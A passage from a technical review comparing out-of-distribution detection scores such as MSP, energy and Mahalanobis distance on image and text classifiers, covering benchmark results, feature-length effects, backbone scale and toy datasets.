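These groups may be too small. The expanded version does not correct its pairwise tests for multiple comparisons, and 20 scores make 190 pairs, so some differences will look significant by chance. The blocks also include the same results twice, once under AURC and once under AUGRC, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

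### The leaders in each group

The table lists the scores that appear most often in the top groups.

| Test | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on known classes | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

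GEN is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are. CTM takes the cosine of the angle between the features and the closest class's weights in the last layer. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by the image's similarity to confidently classified training images.

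On VGG-13, scores based on probabilities are best at catching ordinary mistakes, those based on logits are best at catching near shifts, and those based on feature geometry are best at catching stronger shifts. This pattern broadly holds for all three training methods, which differ in how they train the network to represent uncertainty. The division isn't strict, because Energy, which is computed from logits, is still among the best scores on the middle sets, and CTM and fDBD use the last layer's weights as well as the features.

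These results offer little support for Mahalanobis distance. Scaling the features to unit length improved it in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer ones, but even the scaled version rarely reached a top group. The study did not include relative Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance, so its results can't be used to check OpenOOD's findings for those two.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that energy and maximum logit fall behind on far sets because both scores grow with the length of the feature vector, though they call this explanation exploratory. Suppose every class has weights of length one and no bias. A known image with features of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 to its class gets a logit of 9. A novel image with features of length 20 and a cosine of 0.5 gets a logit of 10, and so looks more familiar. CTM ignores length, so it ranks the two correctly.

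The VGG-13 comparison also has a flaw. Each score used the training setting that gave it the lowest AUGRC on validation data, so different scores could use different networks. In one of the CIFAR-10 settings, energy and maximum logit used networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, while CTM and fDBD used networks trained without it. Some of the differences in rank may come from the networks rather than the scores. On the transformer, nearly every score used the same setting for a given dataset.

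### GradNorm and reconstruction error on the transformer

According to the paper's abstract, GradNorm and kernel PCA reconstruction error are consistently competitive on the transformer. Kernel PCA applies a non-linear function to the length-scaled features and finds the main directions of the training data in the resulting space. The novelty score is how much of an input those directions cannot reproduce. The non-linear function lets the detector follow curved clusters that a Gaussian would fit badly. Kernel PCA was in the top group on the middle sets for three of the four known datasets.

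GradNorm multiplies the size of the feature vector by how far the class probabilities are from uniform, and a large product suggests a familiar input. A fine-tuned transformer probably still has features from pretraining that are unrelated to its new classes and distort both factors. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier therefore kept only the features' main directions for the predicted class. This filtering improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. When every score used its best filter, GradNorm appeared in four top groups on the transformer, up from one before filtering.

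A simpler filter, which keeps only the main directions of all the training data, improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that the narrow directions add noise, although these comparisons do not separate near shifts from far ones.

The paper relates the contrast between the two networks to neural collapse. As training goes on, a classifier's features tend to gather tightly around their class means, while the means line up with the weights of the last layer. VGG-13 comes close to this state and the fine-tuned transformer much less so. The paper then uses measurements of collapse on VGG-13 to learn which scores suit which networks, and applies the result to a ResNet-18 that was not used in the learning.

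For each ResNet-18, the method shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. On middle sets, the shortlists had an average regret, or shortfall from the best score, of 0.88 AUGRC units, compared with 3.56 for always using CTM. But a shortlist has an advantage over a single score on this measure, and even random shortlists of the same size averaged 1.38. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, the method did about as well as a random shortlist. Feature geometry seems to help in choosing a detector only when the new network is closely related to those already studied.

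### When known and novel errors count together

A working system has to handle both kinds of error, so the best score depends on how common each is. Suppose a classifier gets 80 known inputs right and 10 wrong, and also receives 10 novel inputs. A feature-based score ranks every novel input below every correctly classified one, but is no better than chance at separating misclassified known inputs from correct ones. MSP misranks 15% of the pairs of a correct and a novel input, and 10% of the pairs of a correct and a misclassified one.

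| Novel inputs | Misranked pairs, feature-based score | Misranked pairs, MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 + 400 = 400 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| 50 | 0 + 400 = 400 | 600 + 80 = 680 |

With 10 novel inputs, MSP has the lower AUGRC even though it is the worse novelty detector. With 50, the feature-based score wins.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argued for evaluating novelty detectors together with scores meant to catch ordinary mistakes. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. According to Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, MSP consistently beat more sophisticated scores on most of these shifts, and methods designed for OOD detection did better only on new classes that also appeared in a different kind of image.

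This resembles the reversals on OpenOOD, where several detectors beat MSP only on far sets. It also fits Techapanurak and Okatani's result that MSP predicted a classifier's error rate on corrupted images much better than Mahalanobis distance did. Some of MSP's success on FD-Shifts comes from catching mistakes on known classes, so it is weaker evidence that MSP detects near-shift novelty well than it may seem.

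Detectors rank differently on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy images and brain scans, with 14 datasets covering both near and far shifts. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most of these tests, and that many methods that work on ordinary photographs failed on these images. ViM and Residual, the part of ViM that ignores the logits, gave inconsistent results.

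This may be because medical tasks often have fewer classes and less varied images. With few classes, the last layer may discard much of the information in the features. But few classes do not favour every feature-based score. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP, but plain Mahalanobis distance did not.

Another medical study, by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), seems to contradict Gutbrod and colleagues' results. According to Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, the study tested scores on skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans, and no advanced score consistently beat MSP. It used AURC and counted the classifier's mistakes under shifts such as image noise and a change of data source, while Gutbrod and colleagues measured how well detectors separate known data from novel data. The two studies also used different images and mostly different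 scores, so the choice of what to count as an error may explain only part of the disagreement.

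## Pretrained image models: how the backbone changes the ranking

Most of the studies so far used different networks, and changing the network alone can change which detector performs best. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 pretrained ImageNet-1K classifiers, including two vision transformers that differ only in the learning rate and image augmentation used in their final training on ImageNet-1K. Both have the same design and started from the same network, which was pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection. They are about equally accurate, at 84.5% and 85.1%.

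The table gives their FPR@95 on the near and far sets of *OpenOOD v1.5*. Here, FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts, so lower is better.

| Final training | Score | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | MSP | 64.4% | 34.5% |
| First recipe | Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 13.0% |
| Second recipe | MSP | 69.4% | 46.0% |
| Second recipe | Mahalanobis | 77.4% | 38.7% |

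With the first recipe, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on both near and far shifts. With the second, it still beats MSP on far shifts but does worse on near ones. The test images and detectors are the same, so the reversal must come from the features.

### Why the length of the features matters

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If features follow a Gaussian, the vectors' length should hardly vary, because large and small values balance out over many features. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

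Real features have different means and variances, so Müller and Hein fitted the class Gaussians to the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B, a transformer, and drew samples from those Gaussians. The samples varied little in length, while the actual feature vectors varied much more, both between and within classes.

The shared covariance matrix also fitted the classes badly on SwinV2-B, where a class's variance in a given direction typically differed from the shared variance by about half. The transformer trained with the first recipe above had a typical difference of about a fifth, and its feature lengths were close to those expected under a Gaussian.

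Müller and Hein tested whether feature length drives the novelty score by rescaling the SwinV2-B features of OOD images and leaving the ID features alone. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the length, but it accepted all of them when they halved it, and it also accepted a vector of zeros.

The formula explains how a vector of zeros can look familiar. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly D, the number of features, because each direction adds 1 on average. A vector of zeros has the distance

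minᵢ μᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ μᵢ

which depends only on how far the class means lie from the origin. Suppose there are 1,024 features, and the nearest class mean is two standard deviations from the origin in 100 directions and at zero in the rest. The vector of zeros then has a squared distance of 100 × 2² = 400, while a typical training image has about 1,024. No training image looks like the vector of zeros, but the detector flags only distances that are too large, so it accepts a distance that is far too small.

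### Blank images

This weakness matters in practice because very simple images often produce short feature vectors. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on synthetic images such as noise, stripes and plain colours. The paper calls these unit tests because any detector ought to pass them. On one pretrained convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, grey and white image.

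This result is the opposite of what the detector's reputation suggests. Distance in feature space need not match how different two images look to a person. A blank image is a far shift by any ordinary definition, since it differs from a photograph in both content and style, but it activates the network only weakly, so its features can land near the origin. Müller and Hein found that noise images tend to have shorter feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, whereas those of NINCO photographs are often longer.

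Müller and Hein count a unit test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. Plain Mahalanobis distance fails an average of 9.1 of the 17 tests across the 39 networks they list, and it passes every test on only four networks. Other scores can fail too. *In or Out?* reports that, on one version of CLIP, a score based on cosine similarity failed 15 tests, while a softmax-based score failed one.

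### Scaling the features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales the feature vectors of both training images and new inputs to length one. It then recomputes the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled training features. This keeps the detector from treating an input as familiar just because its feature vector is short.

The shared covariance matrix also fits better after scaling. On SwinV2-B, the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance fell from about a half to about a third. False alarms were also spread more evenly across classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

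Scaling lowered the average FPR@95 over the five OOD sets on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with the first recipe, whose feature lengths were already even. The third is a ResNet-50.

Scaling features to unit length reduced the average number of failed unit tests from 9.1 to 3.3 and raised the number of networks that pass them all from 4 to 19. Of the 20 networks that still fail at least one, 16 were trained only on ImageNet-1K. One of those 16, a DeiT3 transformer, failed 14 tests before scaling and 15 after. Scaling removes one reason a detector might accept blank images, but the direction of their features can still resemble that of a known class.

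### Which reversals remain

Müller and Hein combine near and far sets in their summary figures but also publish results for the two groups separately. These are the averages over all 44 networks.

| Score | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Energy | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Maximum logit | 62.0% | 40.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% |
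| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Averages can hide reversals on individual networks, so the next table compares each score with MSP on each of the 44 networks and counts the outcomes. The last column counts ties and networks where the score loses to MSP on both groups.

| Score | Wins on both | Loses near, wins far | Wins near, loses far | Other |
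|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 30 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 40 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 8 | 27 | 0 | 9 |

On 12 networks, plain Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on far-shift benchmarks but loses to it on near-shift ones. Seven of the near-shift losses are under three points, but those on the two SwinV2 networks with larger pretraining are 13.8 and 15.3 points. On most of the networks tested, Mahalanobis distance wins on both groups of benchmarks, so the ranking does not reverse.

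That includes a ResNet-50, the architecture on which plain Mahalanobis distance trailed MSP on both of the OpenOOD leaderboard's ImageNet-1K lists. Müller and Hein used differently trained weights, with which plain Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 5.2 points on near sets and 34.0 on far sets. It also has a higher AUROC over all five sets, 86.5% against 77.5%, so the change of measure does not explain the different result.

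With features scaled to unit length, Mahalanobis distance still changes rank with MSP on only one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which teaches a network to place images of the same class close together. There it is 0.8 points worse than MSP on the near sets and 16.4 points better on the far ones. The near-shift loss comes from SSB-hard, since on NINCO Mahalanobis distance is one point better. Unscaled Mahalanobis distance also does worst on this network, accepting 98.2% of near images and 93.7% of far ones. Contrastive training scales features to unit length, so their original lengths probably mean little.

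Nearest-neighbour distance and MSP swap rank on 27 networks, even though nearest-neighbour distance also uses unit-length features, so removing the length is not enough to prevent reversals. Mahalanobis distance also divides by the variance in each direction, which probably helps on near shifts once feature lengths no longer distort the distance.

Relative Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features shows the opposite reversal on four networks, winning on near shifts and losing on far shifts. All four are ResNets with 2,048 features, and the subtraction cancels more than half of the feature directions. On one ResNet-50, the relative score wrongly accepts 62.4% of near-shift images, compared with 80.7% for MSP, but it wrongly accepts 75.7% of far-shift images, compared with 66.2% for MSP. This fits the earlier finding that the cancelled directions can carry the signal of a far shift.

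Comparing the relative and plain scores without scaling shows the same trade-off. For 11 of the 44 networks, the relative score does better than the plain score on near sets and worse on far sets, and no network shows the opposite pattern.

MSP is also a weak baseline. Energy beats it on near sets for many pretrained networks, so plain Mahalanobis distance and energy swap rank between near and far sets on 15 networks. Scaling reduces that number to three. One of them is SwinV2-B with larger pretraining, whose results follow.

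| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8% | 48.2% | 21.1% | 51.7% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 47.8% | 38.3% | 13.9% | 50.9% | 26.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.4% | 58.2% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 23.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 62.0% | 31.3% | 1.6% | 28.7% | 9.7% |

Here, too, the reversal depends on SSB-hard, because scaled Mahalanobis distance beats energy on NINCO by seven points. Müller and Hein also caution that most OpenOOD sets contain some images of known classes, which a good detector should accept. NINCO has been cleaned of such images, so its results deserve more weight.

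### Changing the length by a chosen amount

Unit length does not suit every network, as the transformers trained with the first recipe show. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, therefore let the amount of scaling vary. They replace each feature vector f with

f / ‖f‖^β

and compute Mahalanobis distance from the result. The direction stays the same, and a length of r becomes r^(1 − β). An exponent β of 0 leaves the features unchanged and an exponent of 1 gives unit length. With β = 0.5, lengths of 16 and 64 become 4 and 8, so one vector is twice as long as the other instead of four times. A negative exponent widens the gap between them.

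Janiak and colleagues found that the best exponent varied widely between networks and OOD sets. Since a real system has no OOD images to tune on, they choose the exponent from two properties of the ID features.

The first is the local dimension m, which measures in how many independent directions the features spread out around a typical image. If they spread in m directions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r^m. Doubling the distance doubles the number if m is 1 and quadruples it if m is 2. With distances r₁ to r₅₀ to the 50 nearest neighbours, the estimate for one image is

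m = −50 / (log(r₁/r₅₀) + … + log(r₅₀/r₅₀))

and Janiak and colleagues average it over many images.

The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. This is measured by the slope s of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that most of the variation lies in a few directions.

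They then proceed as follows:

1. Try a range of exponents from −2 to 2 on held-out ImageNet training images.
2. For each exponent, rescale the features and compute the product P = m × |s|.
3. Average the values of P at the two ends of the range.
4. Choose the exponent, excluding the two ends, whose P is farthest from that average.

If P is 3, 5, 8, 6 and 3 for exponents of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the ends average 3 and the rule selects an exponent of 0. The rule selects the exponent at the top of a hump-shaped curve or the bottom of a U-shaped one. If the curve has no clear turning point, it selects the exponent with the largest P.

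The next table gives average FPR@95 over five OOD sets and twelve backbones, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | Original features | Unit length | Chosen exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

On the same tests, MSP averaged 52.7%, the maximum logit 53.0%, nearest-neighbour distance 40.1% and ViM 38.2%. Switching from a logit-based score to Mahalanobis distance therefore helped far more than tuning the exponent.

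The chosen exponent helps most where scaling features to unit length worsens detection. On the larger of the two transformers that Müller and Hein found to get worse with scaling, unit length raised FPR@95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen exponent kept it at 25.3%. Across a wider set of 21 backbones, the chosen exponent beat both the original and the unit-length features on ten and did worse than at least one of them on seven. Its average FPR@95 across the set was 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for unit length.

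It is less clear why the rule works. Across backbones, detection tends to be better when the product P is lower, yet within a single backbone the rule usually picks the exponent with the highest P. Janiak and colleagues relate the choice to how much the scores of ID images vary, but the formula they fitted to predict that variation from the geometry correlated with it only moderately (median rank correlation 0.54).

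(Absolute figures from the two papers should not be mixed. For one identical set of network weights, Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 84.5% and Janiak and colleagues 78.5%, so their procedures must differ somewhere.)

### Near and far in the twelve-backbone comparison

Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance tie at 37.2% overall, and they also perform almost identically on near and far shifts taken separately. In the published results for each dataset, averaged over the twelve backbones, plain distance accepts 58.9% of near images and relative distance 58.8%, and both accept 22.7% of far ones.

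However, the relative score leads by 2.1 points on one near set, NINCO, and trails by 2.0 on the other, SSB-hard. Whether it appears better for near shifts therefore depends on which set is used.

Fine-tuning matters more. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score helps most on networks that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, as Ren and colleagues had found on other data. On a version of EVA02, a pretrained transformer, it lowered FPR@95 from 56.5% to 36.7%. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, is an exception. The relative score raised its FPR@95 from 33.8% to 41.4% and did worse on all five OOD sets.

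The maximum logit beat Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features on all four of the 21 backbones that had no fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, and lost to it on the other 17. Its FPR@95 was the lowest of the ten scores tested (25.8%) on a BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on a larger ImageNet collection, but the highest (65.9%) on a large DeiT3 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Four backbones are too few to establish a rule, and since these four have no ready-made output layer for the thousand classes, the result also depends on how one was supplied. Still, the twelve-backbone average includes none of the four, so it understates how well the maximum logit can perform.

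The useful directions in feature space also differ between backbones. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance using only the widest or only the narrowest directions. Some networks needed only a few wide directions to reach their best result, while others needed most of them. One transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection got its best result mainly from the narrow ones. Ren and colleagues' finding that narrow directions add noise on near shifts may therefore not apply to every backbone.

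### Two detectors on larger and larger models

If the features matter this much, better features might make the choice of detector unimportant. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested this with two detectors that need no class labels, on 59 backbone-task pairs, without fine-tuning any backbone.

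Their first detector is the background distance that relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts. The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the density of the training features close to the input. It trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from the features and thereby learns the slope of their log-density. If g is this slope at an input and κ measures how quickly the slope changes there, the detector computes

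T = ‖g‖² / κ

For a standard Gaussian with D features, g is −f and κ is D, so T equals ‖f‖²/D and is close to 1 for a typical input. A vector of zeros gives T = 0. ReSCOPED scores each input by how rare its value of T is among the training data, so it can flag values that are too low as well as too high. In principle this should help it detect blank images, but Barkley and colleagues did not test them.

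The image results below use three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ImageNet-200 supplies the known classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO supply the OOD images. The text results use BERT and three sizes of the language model Qwen3, with sentences from film reviews as ID data and text from other collections as OOD data. All scores are AUROC, so higher is better.

| Backbone | Mahalanobis, no labels | ReSCOPED | Gap in points |
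|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| DINOv3, base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 |
| BERT | 96.5% | 80.2% | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 93.9% | 76.4% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93.4% | 87.6% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 95.1% | 94.9% | 0.2 |

The ranking of Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED reverses between the small and base versions of DINOv3, and their scores are almost equal on the large version. With BERT, Mahalanobis distance does better on film reviews, but ReSCOPED leads by 81.5% to 79.1% on CLINC, the collection of written requests. On all three sizes of Qwen3, the two are within a percentage point of each other on CLINC.

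The gap closes on film reviews because ReSCOPED improves. Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse on the largest Qwen3 than on BERT, so a larger model did not improve every detector.

Many of the other image tasks provide little evidence about convergence, because both detectors score close to 100% on them and so can't differ by much. The ImageNet-200 results are stronger evidence, since an AUROC of 88% leaves room for a difference. But they cover only one family of backbones, in three sizes.

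A larger backbone improved detection of the near shift but not the far one. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, moving from the small to the large DINOv3 raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance against CIFAR-100 from 86.4% to 97.0%. Against house numbers, it fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.3%. The gap between the two AUROCs shrank from 13.3 points to 1.3.

On earlier versions of DINO, house numbers were even harder to detect than CIFAR-100.

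| Backbone, base size | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| DINOv2 | 82.9% | 95.2% |
| DINOv3 | 99.0% | 92.3% |

These figures are for Mahalanobis distance, and ReSCOPED shows the same pattern. House numbers are the usual far shift for CIFAR-10, but they are the harder case with two of the three backbones. A dataset can be far from the training data in one feature space and comparatively close in another.

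### Scale and the logit-based scores

Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors, both feature-based, so we cannot tell from their results whether scale also closes the gap to MSP, energy or the maximum logit. They note that other families of detectors remain untested. Müller and Hein's 44 networks provide some evidence, because many belong to model families that come in several sizes.

In those families, the gap to MSP does not close. The table gives FPR@95 on the near sets for three sizes of ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K.

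| Size | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Base | 69.6% | 66.9% | 55.0% |
| Large | 69.8% | 62.4% | 53.6% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance trails MSP on the smallest network and leads it by 7.4 points on the largest, while the unit-length version's lead grows from 12.2 to 16.2 points. The families contain 13 groups of networks with similar designs and pretraining but different sizes. In 11 of them, the unit-length version leads MSP by more on the largest network than on the smallest. Some of the larger networks also use bigger images or more training data, so size may not be the only cause.

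Even on a strong backbone, two feature-based detectors can perform very differently. The most accurate of the 44 networks is a large EVA02 transformer, with an ImageNet accuracy of 90.1%. With this network, nearest-neighbour distance accepts 40.2% of OOD images on the near sets, while Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features accepts 28.7%. MSP accepts 38.3% on the near sets, slightly less than nearest-neighbour distance. On the far sets, MSP accepts 19.5% and nearest-neighbour distance 16.1%, so the order of these two detectors still reverses.

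## Why neither family wins everywhere, and whether combining them helps

A strong backbone does not settle which detector to use. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue that no detector is best in general. They start with two artificial datasets so simple that the classifier makes no mistakes on known classes.

### Two toy datasets

Both datasets consist of points on a plane. One score is a linear classifier's MSP, and the other is the distance from a test point to the nearest training point.

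In the first dataset, the known classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the new points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A boundary halfway between the known classes is about 5.7 units from the centre of each and 17.7 units from the centre of the new points. A linear classifier is more confident about points further from its boundary, so it gives every new point a higher top probability than every known one. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance score has 100%.

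In the second dataset, the new points cluster around the origin, between the two known classes. One known class has nine points on a ring centred at (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has fifteen points on a ring centred at (8, 8). The new points lie closer to the boundary than the known ones, so MSP reaches 100%. But a new point is typically about 1.1 units from the middle of the stray points, while neighbours on the first ring are 1.7 units apart. Many held-out ring points therefore look more isolated than the new points, and the distance score gets 32.5%.

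The first dataset resembles a far shift and the second a near one, but the second result depends on how distance is measured. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distances to each class's training points and took the smallest average, the AUROC rose from 32.5% to 100%, because a few stray training points have little effect on an average. The example shows a weakness of nearest-neighbour distance that other distance scores may not share.

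### Sixteen real pairs

Tajwar and colleagues then trained 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and tested them on 16 pairs of known and new datasets. They used Mahalanobis distance at a single layer, without perturbing inputs or tuning on OOD images. It beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs.

Both exceptions are near shifts. A network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on CIFAR-10 in one and on STL-10 in the other. Both test sets contain everyday objects and animals, and their classes are almost the same. The table gives AUROC for these two pairs and three others, first with all the training data and then with a tenth of it.

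| Known | New | MSP, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | MSP, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 80.7% | 88.1% | 55.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 89.7% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 89.7% |

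In the CIFAR-100 rows with all the data, Mahalanobis distance trails MSP by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 but leads it by 7.4 on house numbers. Both results come from the same training setup, unlike those from Ren's and Lee's teams.

The CIFAR-10 network does not fit the pattern, because Mahalanobis distance leads by 3.0 points on the near shift and by 0.1 on house numbers. At a threshold that catches 95% of the new images in the near shift, MSP also flags 68.9% of the known ones, while Mahalanobis distance flags 39.8%. With the smaller ResNets on the OpenOOD leaderboard, Mahalanobis distance scored below MSP on the same pair of datasets, so the result depends on the network as well as the images.

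With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on only 7 of the 16 pairs, and three of those wins are AUROC ties that Tajwar and colleagues broke with a second measure. But Mahalanobis distance's lead on house numbers grows to 29.2 points for the CIFAR-10 network and 26.5 for the CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-10 network now shows a large reversal, though it showed none with all the training data.

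Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. For 512 features, it has more than 130,000 separate entries. In support of this, a simpler score without a covariance matrix, which averages squared distances to 20 training images per class, beats Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs with little data but on only 4 with all of it. However, the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 79.3% to 37.4% with less data, so poorer features may explain part of the change.

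ODIN, by contrast, beat Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the training data and on 13 with a tenth of it. Even a ranking averaged over many test sets may therefore reverse for a user with less training data. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and that researchers should study narrower versions of it.

### Splitting the error with an oracle

The toy datasets show that feature-based scores can fail, but not why they fail on real images. To find out, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and, for each OOD set, trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known images from those of new ones. They call this classifier an oracle, and it learns from examples of the new images, which no real detector would have. Its AUROC on held-out images indicates how much information about novelty the features contain.

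They also gave Mahalanobis distance a smaller advantage. They found the directions along which the known and new features, taken together, vary most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. Comparing plain Mahalanobis distance with this version and with the oracle splits its error into three parts. Suppose plain Mahalanobis distance scores 75%, the version with chosen directions 87% and the oracle 94%. Of the 25 points missing from a perfect score, 12 come from irrelevant directions, 6 from features that the oracle cannot tell apart, and 7 from other causes.

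In the real tests, choosing the directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. On the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle, so most of the avoidable error on those networks came from measuring distance in the wrong directions.

The other part of the error occurs when a network hasn't learned what separates the new class from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. It classified the three known classes with about 95% accuracy, but the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. To recognize cats, the network only had to distinguish them from vehicles, and dogs can share the features that do this.

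Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based score. That claim is slightly too strong, because their oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. They also tried only four values for the number of directions, so irrelevant directions may account for more of the error than they measured.

### The best directions depend on what is new

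The chosen directions differ between kinds of novelty, so a detector cannot rely on one set for all of them. On the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a near-shift set of classes outside ImageNet-1K, improved detection on that set but made it clearly worse on textures and iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why modelling the known data better cannot solve this. Known inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and new inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector with a perfect model of the known data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that treats larger values as more novel reaches 92.1%, although it ignores how the known data are distributed. If the new inputs had mean −2 instead, the first detector would still reach 85.5%, but the second would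 fall to 7.9%.

In general, the odds that an input x is new are proportional to

p(x | new) / p(x | known)

and training data give no information about the numerator. Every detector has to assume something about it, if only implicitly. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, assumes that new classes scatter like the old ones, which suits near shifts better than far ones. A single score could be best on both only if the same assumption suited both.

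Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both meant to identify useful directions from known data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved on plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but for the transformers they helped very little or made results worse. In every case, Li and colleagues got better results by using the new images to choose the directions.

A closer fit to the known data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted the class Gaussians used in Mahalanobis distance to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. The fit to the known data got steadily worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that dividing by tiny variances adds noise on near shifts.

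### Ambiguous is not the same as new

Logit-based scores don't use distances, but they can flag an image as novel when its label is only ambiguous, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues noted for MSP. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the thousand classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

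The opposite mistake is high confidence on a new image. All the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing on photographs of striped patterns, one class in the Textures collection. The networks' confidence was as high on these patterns as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

One proposed fix is to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters by averaging over many parameter values that fit the data. But more training data leaves fewer such values, so this uncertainty shrinks even when the new class is absent from that data. In a test with three known classes, Li and colleagues found that detection performance fell as they added training data, approaching that of an ordinary classifier.

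The scores can still be useful despite these failures. Unusual features and uncertain labels often accompany novelty, which is why detectors do well on many benchmarks, but how often each does depends on what is new.

### Larger networks leave part of the problem

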